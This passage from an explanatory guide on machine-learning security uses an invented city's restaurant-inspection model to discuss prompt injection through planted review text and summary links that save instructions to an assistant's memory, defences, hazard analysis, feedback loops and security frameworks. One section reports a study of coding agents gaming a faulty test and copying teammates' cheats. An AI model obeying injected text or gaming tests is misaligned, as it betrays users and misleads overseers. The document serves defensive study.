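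The remaining quarter of the chatbots' answers isn't comparable with Alyukov and colleagues' 5 percent, because NPR counted confused answers as failures, whereas the study counted only answers that supported the false claim. When NPR looked only at answers that didn't challenge the story at all, the chatbots did better than ordinary search results, where sometimes every relevant link on the first page repeated the story. An organisation worried about propaganda would therefore gain little by going back to ordinary search. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich whom NPR interviewed, has found that AI tools make more mistakes when reliable sources are scarce, and that fact-checks can greatly improve their answers once they enter the training data. Publishing accurate pages on neglected subjects may therefore help more than taking down false ones.

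### Separating instructions from content

Microsoft lists content separation among Copilot's defences, along with filters for known attacks, but gives no figures for how well separation works. It should help with the restaurant owner's planted sentence, because the software receives that sentence as part of a review. It helps less with the companies' summary buttons, whose links put the words in the box where a user types. A program that sorts text by where it arrived would treat those words as the user's own. To tell them apart, the assistant would have to record that a link had supplied the words.

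Separation can't help with Germain's page because the page contained a false statement, not an instruction, and assistants are supposed to use statements they find on web pages.

The invented city can get more dependable separation by having the language model read each review on its own, with a fresh copy of the city's instructions, and having an ordinary program add up the results. The owner's thirteenth review may still corrupt its own result, but the model never reads it alongside the other twelve, so the count stays at three and the score at 76. Reading 1,000 reviews separately costs a little more than reading them in batches, and the model can no longer detect that two reviews describe the same dinner.

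### Corroboration from sources that are really independent

A false statement calls for a second source. If each of three websites has a 10 percent chance of being wrong about something, and their mistakes are unrelated and would all look the same, the chance that all three are wrong together is

$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1=0.001$$

If all three copied the statement from one page, the chance is still 10 percent. Counting websites doesn't show whether they share a source. The $14 purchase put an invented research topic on five websites, so a rule that required three would have accepted it.

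Liu and colleagues suggest looking for signs that posts share an origin, such as nearly identical wording, publication within a few minutes, or accounts that suddenly change subject. They haven't tested these signs as a defence, and honest news agencies also supply many websites with the same text at once. Zhang and colleagues tested several defences. Removing every page that the public can edit stopped their attack but made the reports worse, and simple filters on the agents' inputs and outputs didn't reliably find the planted text.

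For the invented city, evidence is independent when it arrives by different routes. Someone can buy twenty reviews in an afternoon, but it is harder to arrange a failed inspection when the inspector is following a rota. In a data void, there may be no independent evidence, and an assistant should then state that its answer rests on a single page and preferably name the page's owner. Readers would probably have doubted Germain's title if they had known that the only evidence for it came from Germain's own website.

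### Limits on what the reading model can do

Both separation and corroboration can fail, so the operator should also limit the harm a deceived model could do. The model that reads the city's reviews only needs to answer a few fixed questions about whether a review mentions illness, vermin or some other danger. It doesn't need to open the complaint file, send email or save anything to memory. The city can enforce these limits with ordinary access restrictions, which work here because the city controls the program's permissions.

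With those limits, an injected instruction can at worst produce false answers about the review that contains it, and the reviewer could have achieved the same by writing a false review. The limits don't prevent false reviews, but the city's cap of 3 points on favourable reviews already restricts their effect. These limits are the strongest of the four defences against injection because they still work when the model fails to recognise an attack.

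The limits are harder to accept for a general assistant, which people use because it can read their mail, search the web and act on what it finds. A company can still divide the work between two models, so that one reads unfamiliar pages without access to anything private and returns only fixed types of information, such as dates or prices, to a second that can act. The assistant then can't give the user any useful information from those pages that doesn't fit those types.

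### Asking a person to confirm

The software can wait for a person's approval before taking the actions that remain, such as sending a message or saving a memory. The person needs to see the exact action and the original text behind it. A summary by the same model isn't enough, because the planted instruction may have influenced it. With the summary buttons, an assistant could show the sentence it was about to save, name the website that supplied it, and save nothing until the user agreed. Few people who only wanted a summary would agree to save an instruction to trust a company in every future conversation.

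Confirmation works only if the requests are rare enough for people to read them. If a clerk in the invented city spent five minutes on each of the month's 1,000 reviews, the work would take 83 hours, and the clerk would soon start approving them without reading them. The city could ask the clerk to check a new review only if it would move a restaurant across the threshold of 70. If that happened 30 times a month, the checks would take two and a half hours.

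## Tracing a manipulated prediction through the decisions that follow

A clerk who checks doubtful reviews will still let some false ones through, and false complaints by telephone are even harder to catch. Once a false report has changed a score, the invented city needs to know the downstream effects, which are the changes in later decisions, people or data that follow from one prediction. It can find them by following one wrong score forward and asking at each point who acts on it and what they write down afterwards.

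### Twenty clean restaurants on the list

Suppose rivals in the invented city make false complaints about 20 clean restaurants in the same week. Each complaint adds 6 points, so three are enough to raise a restaurant from 62 to 80. Now 120 restaurants score 70 or more, but the inspectors can still make only 100 visits. They take the highest scores and leave out 20 restaurants that they would otherwise have visited. If those 20 were average for the list, 40 percent of them have serious violations, and the number the inspectors fail to find is

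$$20\times0.40=8$$

They find 32 violations that week instead of 40. The owners of the 20 clean restaurants also bear a cost. Each would pay at most $600 to avoid a visit, so the total is $12,000.

The estimate of eight assumes that all 100 visits are assigned by score, with none reserved for a rota, and that none of the 20 accused kitchens has a serious violation. It also assumes that the displaced restaurants were average, which is probably too pessimistic because they had the lowest scores on the list. If a quarter of them had serious violations, the inspectors would miss five. The displaced restaurants still score above 70, so the inspectors may reach them a week late if the false complaints stop.

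The effect on the data can last longer. Inspectors record that 20 complaints turned up no serious violations, and the clerk adds those results to the training table. Suppose the table already held 200 visits that followed a complaint, and inspectors had found serious violations in 100 of them. One week of false complaints lowers that rate from 50 percent to about 45. Ten such weeks lower it to 25 percent if no honest complaints arrive in the meantime. The retrained model might then add only 3 points for a complaint instead of 6.

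A cook now reports rats in a restaurant that scores 66. Under the old model, the complaint would have raised the score to 72 and led to an inspection, but under the new one it raises the score only to 69. No inspector visits, so the training table never gets the row that would have shown the cook was right. A model whose inputs included the number of complaints that arrived on the same day might learn to give less weight only to sudden bursts, but the city would have to supply that number.

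### Starting from the harm

Safety engineers can trace problems like this with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed for systems in which an accident can happen even though every part works as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the ferries moved, the device disabled the rental cars on board, and the ferry system stopped until tow trucks arrived. An engineer who tested the device and the ferry separately would have found nothing wrong with either.

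The analyst begins by listing losses, meaning harm to anything that the people involved value. In the invented city, diners could fall ill, an honest owner could lose business, and a cook who complains could lose a job. The analyst then lists the hazards, which are conditions of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. One hazard is that a kitchen with a serious violation goes more than four weeks without a visit. "Someone fools the model" would be a poor entry because it is only one possible cause of that hazard, and an analyst who started there might overlook another, such as a bribed inspector. The analyst then reverses the hazard to get a constraint that the city must enforce, which is that inspectors visit every kitchen with a serious violation within four weeks.

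The next step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. Officials set the threshold and the budget, the scoring program produces the list, inspectors visit kitchens and can close them, and owners run the kitchens. Arrows pointing down stand for control actions, such as an order to inspect, and arrows pointing up stand for feedback, such as an inspection result. The earlier map of data flows showed who could influence each part of the system. This diagram adds the purpose of each decision and the information that the person or program making it needs.

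The analyst then asks when each control action would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas list four possibilities: somebody fails to take the action, takes it when it does harm, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The analyst has to state the circumstances in each case, since an action that was always unsafe would not be included in the design.

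Finally, the analyst asks why each unsafe action might happen. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, uses a spacecraft to show how false data can be the answer. Vibration in the legs of a lander produced a signal that it had touched down while it was still in the air. The control program registered a landing and switched off the engines, and the lander crashed. A false complaint has a similar effect on the inspectors' list. In the invented city, the last two steps give this table for the action "send an inspector":

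| How the action becomes unsafe | Circumstances in the invented city | Data that could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | A kitchen with rats scores 69 | Bought reviews, or a model that has learned to discount complaints |
| Somebody takes it when it does harm | An inspector visits a clean kitchen while a dirty one waits | False complaints from rivals |
| It comes too late | An inspector arrives six weeks after the first illness | A complaint that a clerk files under the wrong restaurant |
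| It stops too soon | An inspector skips the storeroom to finish the day's list | A burst of complaints that lengthens the list |

The analyst should also look for correct orders that nobody carries out properly, for example when the list is right but the inspector takes a bribe. This last step depends heavily on the analyst's imagination. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal procedure, partly to help new practitioners who may get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

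### Whether the method finds more than a checklist

Leveson and Thomas report in their handbook that in every comparison with older techniques, STPA found all the causes that those techniques found and many more. In some comparisons the analysts didn't know that an accident had already happened, and only STPA found its cause. That is a good test, but the handbook gives no figures, and Leveson and Thomas developed the method themselves. They also say it is much cheaper than the alternatives, whereas *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies it to software with machine learning parts, calls it labour-intensive and dependent on experts.

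Several groups have adapted STPA to machine learning. *RL-STPA* (2026) reinterprets the steps for programs that learn by trial and reward, where no engineer has written the rules for choosing an action. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) discusses STPA-Sec, a security version used to look for threats across equipment, software and the people operating them. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) uses the example of a hospital program that warns clinicians about patients. An analyst can see one of the program's hazards only by considering the dataset, the model and the clinician together.

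The fullest recent case study is *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Dutch city where a program called Avola advises caseworkers on who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies written legal rules and doesn't learn from data, so the case is relevant for what happens after the program gives its advice. The researchers worked with eight people from the city, the ombudsman's office and civil society organisations. Six of them marked up a map of the system, and the researchers used the results in a System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

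In one of their scenarios, Avola wrongly advises against paying someone because a government register is out of date. The caseworker trusts the program because it "implements the law", and the person loses the benefit. A complaint then goes back to the caseworker responsible. The city's assessment of the program recorded no error rate, on the grounds that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". If staff handled complaints one at a time and nobody counted them, the city could repeat the mistake without noticing a pattern.

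De Troya and colleagues say that they couldn't have identified these hazards from the city's public register of algorithms alone. But the register is easy to improve on, because it is a short summary for citizens, and a competent engineer's checklist would contain far more. The scenarios are also hypothetical, and the study doesn't report that anyone lost benefits this way. Not everyone found the map useful. One of the ombudsman's staff pointed out that the map's only human connection was the meeting between citizen and caseworker.

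The evidence that STPA beats a component checklist for machine learning consists of plausible examples. The machine learning practitioners consulted for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) thought such methods could be adapted to social and ethical risks, which is encouraging but doesn't compare STPA with a checklist. A fair test would have one team use STPA and another use a checklist on the same system for the same number of hours, then count the real faults each team found.

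*The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) separates first-order risks, which come from the system's design and use, from second-order risks, which arise when the resulting failures affect the world. If a system isn't vulnerable to a first-order risk, an assessor can save time by ruling out the second-order risks that follow from it. But an assessor who looked only for faulty parts could rule out too much, since a part can cause harm without being faulty, as the anti-theft device did when it stopped the ferries.

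### Eight kinds of weakness in two Dutch banks

An organisation that can't afford a full STPA may at least want a list of places to look. Dobbe and Wolters (2024), in *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, built one by collecting 24 vulnerabilities from earlier research and grouping them under eight dimensions. The restaurant examples in this table are invented:

| Dimension | What can go wrong | In the invented city |
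|---|---|---|
| Misspecification | The builders leave out part of the work that the model has to fit | Officials count violations found per visit and ignore how long other restaurants wait |
| Bias and error | The output is wrong, perhaps more often for some groups | Restaurants with outspoken customers score too high |
| Interpretation | People misread the output or rely on it too much | An inspector treats a score of 90 as proof of a dirty kitchen |
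| Performative behaviour | People change what they do because of the model | Owners buy reviews |
| Adaptation | Users work in ways that the designers didn't expect | Inspectors reorder the list to shorten their drive |
| Dynamic change | Conditions or data shift after launch | The review site changes its spam filter |
| Downstream impact | Errors pass into other decisions and records | The licensing office copies an inflated score |
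| Accountability | Nobody clearly answers for the result | The city and the review site each wait for the other to act on fakes |

Dobbe and Wolters then interviewed 18 people in late 2021 and early 2022. Eleven worked for two Dutch banks or for a firm that built one of the banks' models, and seven came from civil society organisations and regulators. One bank used models to decide which alerts about possible money laundering its analysts should investigate. The other used a model to choose which customers to email about investing.

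The interviews revealed several faults outside the models. At the first bank, a new version of a model had to pass checks, but the IT department could change the underlying data without an equivalent check. The bank had also deployed another model without testing it in the analysts' case-handling software, and some of its first alerts arrived with no transactions attached. Departments needed a data-sharing agreement or permission from the output's owner to reuse a model's output, but the bank's privacy officer still described tracking where outputs went as a large challenge.

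A manipulated prediction can still affect decisions after it is corrected if another office has copied it. If the licensing office in the invented city copied the scores of the 20 accused restaurants, a clean inspection would correct the city's own record but not the copy. Months later, an owner might lose a permit for outdoor tables because of a complaint that inspectors had already found to be false. The city should record who receives each score so that a clerk can send them the correction.

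Performative behaviour hardly came up at either bank, although money launderers have good reason to adapt to a model built to detect them. A representative of the Dutch central bank thought the issue very relevant and neglected. The banks may not have had this problem, but Dobbe and Wolters also suggest that staff were unaware of it.

The interviews give only limited support to the eight dimensions. Dobbe and Wolters used the dimensions to sort the answers, so it isn't surprising that the answers fitted them. They also studied only two banks in one heavily regulated country, before the rapid spread of generative AI. They derived ten guidelines from this work, including setting up a multidisciplinary team, agreeing on the system's boundaries, and giving the people involved a way to report problems. They acknowledge that they didn't test the guidelines, so nobody knows yet whether organisations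 that follow them have fewer failures.

### When one model feeds another

The alerts without transactions show how a fault can lie between two programs. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues found the same in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020). Working with Microsoft, they attacked machine learning software that had millions of users and to which they had full access. The weaknesses often lay in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, where making each model more accurate would not have fixed them.

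The invented city could have this problem with two models that detect fake reviews, one by their wording and the other by the history of the account. Suppose that each catches 80 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest reviews, and that their mistakes are unrelated. In a month with 50 bought reviews and 950 honest ones, the result depends on a single line of code:

| Rule for removing a review | Bought reviews removed | Honest reviews removed |
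|---|---|---|
| Both models flag it | 32 of 50 | About 2 of 950 |
| Either model flags it | 48 of 50 | About 93 of 950 |

Neither rule is wrong in itself, but an engineer who chose the first to protect honest diners would let through nine times as many fakes as with the second. The figures also make both rules look better than they are, because they are calculated as if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. A seller of fake reviews who wrote them well and posted them from old accounts would fool both models at once.

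Evtimov and colleagues describe another fault, in which one model fails to stop an invalid input and later models use it anyway. In the invented city, the language model might return a blank for a review in a language it can't process. If the program that adds up the results treats a blank as "no illness", a restaurant whose customers write in that language will look safer than it is. The program should send blanks to a clerk.

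Chains are also slow to repair. Evtimov and colleagues found that software that relied on a model's stored outputs couldn't switch to a corrected model until the new one had produced enough data. Engineers had to keep the old version running in the meantime, so known weaknesses could persist for a long time. The paper is valuable because few outsiders see inside such systems, but it doesn't name the product or count the faults, so readers can't calculate how often they occur.

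### How far people follow wrong advice

Organisations often rely on a person to stop a wrong output before it does harm. De Troya and colleagues, and Dobbe and Wolters, warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a program's advice without enough checking. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias by asking 27 radiologists to grade mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct, and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82 and 46 percent.

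People at work don't always follow wrong predictions so readily. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused the software to show staff some wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong. One likely reason is that the staff had other information, including what the caller had told them. The radiologists were looking at the same scan as the supposed AI, so they had less information to check its suggestion against.

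People can also make worse decisions by ignoring the software. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, by Hyunjin Kim, Edward Glaeser and colleagues, evaluates a trial in a city inspections department. Two algorithms, one simple and one more sophisticated, were much better than the inspectors at predicting where the violations were. But the inspectors often overrode the recommendations, and their decisions didn't improve.

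In the invented city, experienced inspectors might notice that a restaurant with ten clean inspections had suddenly received three complaints. If they postponed visits to 10 of the 20 accused restaurants and went to displaced ones instead, they would find four of the eight missing violations. This works only if the list shows each restaurant's history and the reason for its score. It also helps only with restaurants on the list, because if bought reviews have lowered a restaurant's score to 69, inspectors don't see its name and can't question the score.

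### Feedback loops in predictive policing

The most closely studied case of decisions becoming data is police software that predicts where crimes will occur. Suppose that two districts have the same crime rate and a patrol has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in either. The police send 80 patrols to one and 20 to the other. On average, they will record eight crimes in the first and two in the second, so a program that counts recorded crimes will recommend the same split again.

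Danielle Ensign and colleagues analysed this loop in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), which Dobbe and Wolters cite as a warning against careless retraining. Their model works like drawing coloured balls from an urn. The colour of each ball drawn determines where the next patrol goes, and each crime the patrol finds adds another ball of that colour. If one district has even a slightly higher crime rate, it eventually gets almost all the patrols. They also showed that the program can avoid this by giving less weight to crimes found in places where police go often. In the example, dividing the crimes by the patrols gives 8/80 and 2/20, both 10 percent.

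Evidence from real cities is more limited. *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, applied a published policing algorithm to drug crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent police mainly to districts they already policed heavily, although estimated drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. This was a simulation, and the company behind the algorithm didn't use it for drug crime. A randomised trial in Los Angeles, reported by Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues in 2018, found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when the algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. Brantingham had co-founded the company. The analysts may also have relied on similarly skewed records, in which case the trial could have found no difference even if there was a feedback loop.

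The loop in the invented city works differently because its model learns how often visits find violations, so extra visits to a clean restaurant don't make it look dirty. But false complaints can discredit honest ones, and retraining could settle, as in performative prediction, on a model that keeps inspectors away from the same dirty kitchens. Ensign and colleagues found that crimes reported by residents weaken the policing loop without removing it. The invented city's equivalent of those reports is the complaint line, which the rivals have corrupted, so the city needs its rota of visits that no report can influence.

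### Cheating that spread without an attacker

A bad example in a shared record can also affect programs that read the record directly, without any retraining. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on AI agents that wrote code. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but no outsider attacked the agents. Each agent received a problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents were instructed not to write code just to satisfy the test, but they could report the fault.

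In one experiment, agents could read the code their teammates had submitted. Of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Marking a cheat as rejected gave limited protection. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent.

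One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and in the largest networks the cheating stopped when the agents moved to a second problem. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, so the rates can't be applied to other work. But the results suggest that correcting a shared record may not be enough if the bad example stays in it, though Vaid didn't test whether removing the example would stop the spread. If the invented city used agents to draft inspection reports from earlier ones, it should keep any report it knows to be false away from the agents, and store the original where investigators can find it.

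### Whether the reviews are worth the risk

Tracing the harm also shows that the city may lose very little by giving up online reviews, a source that people can manipulate. *Where Not to Eat?* (2013), by Jun Seok Kang and colleagues, reported that Yelp reviews could separate Seattle restaurants with severe violations from those with none, with more than 82 percent accuracy. Kristen Altenburger and Daniel Ho re-analysed the data in *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?* (2019) and found that the original study had used only 612 of about 13,000 inspections, those with extremely good or extremely bad results. Telling these extremes apart is much easier than ranking all the restaurants in between. On the full data, reviews were less predictive than a restaurant's past inspections, and adding them to what the city already knew did not significantly improve predictions.

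In separate work, Altenburger and Ho found that using consumer reviews to target inspections could disproportionately burden Asian restaurants. That prejudice can arise without manipulation, but a rival could exploit it.

A trial in Las Vegas had better results with public posts. Adam Sadilek and colleagues chose restaurants for inspection using Twitter messages that suggested food poisoning. Inspectors issued citations in 15 percent of those visits, compared with 9 percent of ordinary ones. With only about 70 visits in each group, the difference is roughly four restaurants. The programme looked specifically for people who seemed to be ill, which may be more useful than looking for general praise or criticism. It also ran only briefly, before owners had much reason to respond.

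Suppose inspectors in the invented city find 40 violations in 100 weekly visits when the model uses reviews and 38 when it doesn't. Using reviews then finds two more violations a week. If bought reviews cause inspectors to miss more than two a week, the city would do better to leave reviews out of the score and have a clerk read the ones that mention illness. The city should measure both the gain and the loss after owners have learned that reviews affect the score.

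## Choosing a security framework and checking what it leaves out

The invented city has worked out its threats and defences from its own circumstances. Larger organisations usually start from a framework, a published document that lists risks to look for or describes how to address them. Auditors and customers recognise these documents, so following one helps an organisation show that it took reasonable care. Some frameworks only catalogue attacks, while others set requirements that an assessor can check.

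### Catalogues of attacks

The usual reference for vocabulary is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It classifies attacks by the type of model, the stage of the model's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and it describes mitigations. The latest edition, from March 2025, is voluntary guidance. Someone writing a threat model can use it to check for types of attack they have forgotten, or to make sure that a supplier who promises protection from "poisoning" means the same thing by the word as they do.

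MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, runs ATLAS, a free database of the techniques people use against AI systems. ATLAS grows quickly, so an organisation that uses it should write down which version it used. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025. By November there were 84 techniques and 42 case studies, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, and version 5.4.0 followed in February 2026. MITRE (2026) is also developing scripts that imitate attacks, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

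Since September 2025, ATLAS has rated the evidence for each technique. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked against a realistic system, and a "realized" one has appeared in a real attack. The ratings partly address Apruzzese and colleagues' complaint that researchers rank threats by what is mathematically possible. A small organisation can start with the realized techniques.

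The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks risks instead of cataloguing them all. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) covers software built on large language models. It ranks prompt injection first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", which means giving a model more power to act than it needs. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes OWASP's advice to developers: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." They should instead build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. The invented city did this when it stopped its review-reading model from sending email.

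A separate OWASP list, first published in December 2025, covers agents. OWASP's top ten for machine learning in general would best suit the city's scoring model, but OWASP still marks it as a draft. It includes model skewing, according to Astra, a security company. In this attack, someone feeds false results back to a system that keeps learning, much as the city's bribed inspector did.

### Requirements and risk management

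*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, is the most concrete of the published frameworks. Its 13 principles run from design to the disposal of old models. The provisions under each principle use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. For example, developers shall record where they got public training data, and should include the web address and the date. They shall check and clean data and inputs, and repeat this when they revise a model in response to feedback. Organisations should use independent security testers. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard, and a companion document explains how to assess whether someone has met it.

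ISO/IEC 27090, a newer international standard on security threats to AI, came out on 14 October 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's record, ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026). It covers at least a dozen threats, according to the independent commentary ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, with about a page on what each one is, what it could do to an organisation, and how to detect and mitigate it. The standard gives guidance but sets no requirements, so an organisation that wants a certificate would need ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for managing AI in general.

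NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary and much broader. It divides the work into four functions. In the invented city, "govern" would mean naming the official responsible for the model, and "map" would mean describing how the city uses it and whom it could hurt. "Measure" would cover tests such as the rota visits, and "manage" would cover deciding which problems to fix first. The anonymous summary *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* counts 72 subcategories, but none would show an engineer how to spot a bought review. NIST is now revising the framework (NIST, 2023). In July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

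The table compares the published frameworks on five questions. Each answer is a judgement of how much practical help the document gives, because a single sentence on a subject rarely changes what an organisation does.

| Framework | Training data | Live inputs | Authorised users who manipulate | Affected people who are not users | Effects on later decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST attack taxonomy | Yes | Yes | Partly: some attacks need only ordinary queries | Partly: people whose records are in the training data | No |
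| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | In outline | In outline | In outline, as misuse | Yes | Partly: covers wider impacts, with no method for tracing them |
| MITRE ATLAS | Yes | Yes | Partly: the case studies include Tay | Partly: lists harm to outsiders as a possible result | No |
| OWASP list for language models | Yes | Yes | Partly: a user's own prompt can be the attack | Partly: people whose private information leaks | Partly: wrong answers that trigger wrong actions |
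| ETSI baseline | Yes | Yes | Partly: one recommendation on "unintended influence" | Partly: support during and after an incident | No |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Yes | Yes | Little: mostly concerns outside attackers | Little: written for the system's owner | Little |

### The people with no place in the framework

The first two columns are nearly full because researchers have studied poisoning and evasion for years. The next two are weaker, and ETSI's definitions show why. The invented city is both a "Developer" and a "System Operator", because it built the model and uses it. Its inspectors are "End-users". Restaurant owners, diners and rivals supply most of the data, but they don't use the model, so they belong to none of these groups.

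They might belong to ETSI's last group, "Affected entities", but the published definition covers people who are "not directly affected by AI systems" or by decisions based on them. Taken literally, that excludes the owner whose kitchen the inspectors visit. The "not" may be a drafting mistake, since ETSI elsewhere recommends helping this group during and after a security incident. Even if it is, the help begins only once somebody has recognised an incident, and three false complaints from people entitled to phone in complaints might never be recognised as one.

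ETSI's recommendation on authorised users is also narrow. It is that developers should check that a model's outputs don't give users unintended influence over the system. Following it might have led the city to remove the test page that let owners work out the weights, but not to examine the reviews. The OWASP AI Exchange's *Threats through use*, a more detailed, volunteer-written guide, recognises the underlying problem. It lists attackers who "qualify as an authorized user" as a risk that remains even with access control. ISO27001security criticises ISO/IEC 27090 for largely disregarding insiders, so a city that relied on that standard alone could easily overlook the bribed inspector.

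OWASP's entry on misinformation comes closest to covering later decisions, since it includes cases where a model's wrong answer causes another program to take a wrong action. It doesn't cover a licensing office that copies an inflated score, or false complaints that train the model to give honest ones less weight. An organisation can trace those effects with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which none of the frameworks in the table replaces.

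Combining frameworks fills fewer gaps than expected, because the same people helped write them. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* reports that its contributors supplied 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090 and another 70 to the draft European standard on AI cybersecurity. Shared authorship makes the terminology more consistent, but it also means that agreement between the documents isn't independent evidence that they are complete.

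### What Article 15 requires

All of these frameworks are voluntary unless a contract or law requires them. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will bind providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the organisations that develop such systems and sell them or put them into service. Their systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and maintain it throughout their life.

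The article's fifth paragraph covers attacks by "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five problems: poisoned training data, poisoned components trained by others, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

Whether that includes the owner's twenty friends depends on what "unauthorised" means. Each friend has a valid account, so they are excluded if the word means people with no permission to use a channel, but included if it means people whom nobody has authorised to alter the results. The wider reading suits the purpose of the law better, and a careful provider should plan for it. It also fits the definition of AI cybersecurity in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft standard for this paragraph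 of the Act, which takes the phrase "malicious third parties" from the Act's introduction. Neither reading clearly covers a bribed inspector, who works for the city and is hardly a third party.

The fourth paragraph covers feedback loops and applies even without an attacker. If a system continues to learn after its release, the provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. The invented city's model would qualify because the city keeps retraining it on inspections that the model chose. A company that issues a new version once a year could argue that its model doesn't "continue to learn", even though the same loop runs more slowly. The paragraph also requires resilience to errors arising from a system's interaction with people, which might cover some manipulation that the fifth paragraph misses.

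Article 15 probably wouldn't apply to the city's model even if the city were in the EU. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses, and choosing restaurants to inspect doesn't clearly fall under any of them. Article 15 would cover a bank's model for judging loan applicants.

### Later dates and unfinished standards

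Providers of stand-alone high-risk systems were originally due to comply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment came into force six days before that date (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It moved the date for these systems to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). For high-risk AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

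The law states aims, and technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity": regulators assume it has met the matching legal requirement unless there is evidence to the contrary. A published standard creates this presumption only after the European Commission has reviewed it and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

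EN 18286, the first standard written to support the Act, appeared in July 2026. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, so it will help a provider organise and document its work. It is not the standard for defending a model against manipulation, although *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies responsible for the standard, says that it "changes everything". A provider should check that EN 18286 is listed in the Official Journal before relying on any presumption of conformity.

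The draft of prEN 18282, the standard for Article 15's cybersecurity paragraph, went out for public comment in May 2026. The German comment period closed on 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The draft follows the Act's wording closely, with separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each type of attack, and further clauses on testing. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use another and justify the choice in its documentation. The draft leaves data governance, human oversight and fundamental rights to other rules.

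Criticism of the draft may take a long time to have any effect. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) described an exceptional procedure that skips the final vote on an AI standard if the public enquiry goes well. Comments made during the enquiry are then held for the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, its first edition could still have any gaps that reviewers found in 2026. A provider can use the draft now to plan its tests, but shouldn't treat it as settled.

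### Whether adopting a framework reduces harm

There appears to be no published study showing that organisations that adopt one of these frameworks suffer less harm than similar organisations that don't. ISO/IEC 27090 is too new for such a study, but ATLAS dates from 2021 and NIST's framework from 2023, which is long enough ago for someone to have done one. OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) reports that people downloaded its new list more than 10,000 times in 48 hours, which shows interest but not how anyone used it.

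OWASP has at least begun to compare its advice with recorded incidents. According to Invicti, the list's writers collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and classified the 6,639 that had enough detail. The final ranking gave three quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one quarter to the incidents. The two measures differed sharply for some risks. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incidents. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have fallen out of the top ten on incidents alone.

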